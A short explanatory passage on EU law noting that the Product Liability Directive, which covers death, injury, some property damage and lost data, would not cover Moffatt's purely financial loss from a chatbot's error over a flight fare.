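The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Moffatt. It covers death, injury, damage to some kinds of property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. A customer in the EU who overpaid for a flight because of a chatbot would have to rely on other laws, such as national rules on contracts or misleading statements.
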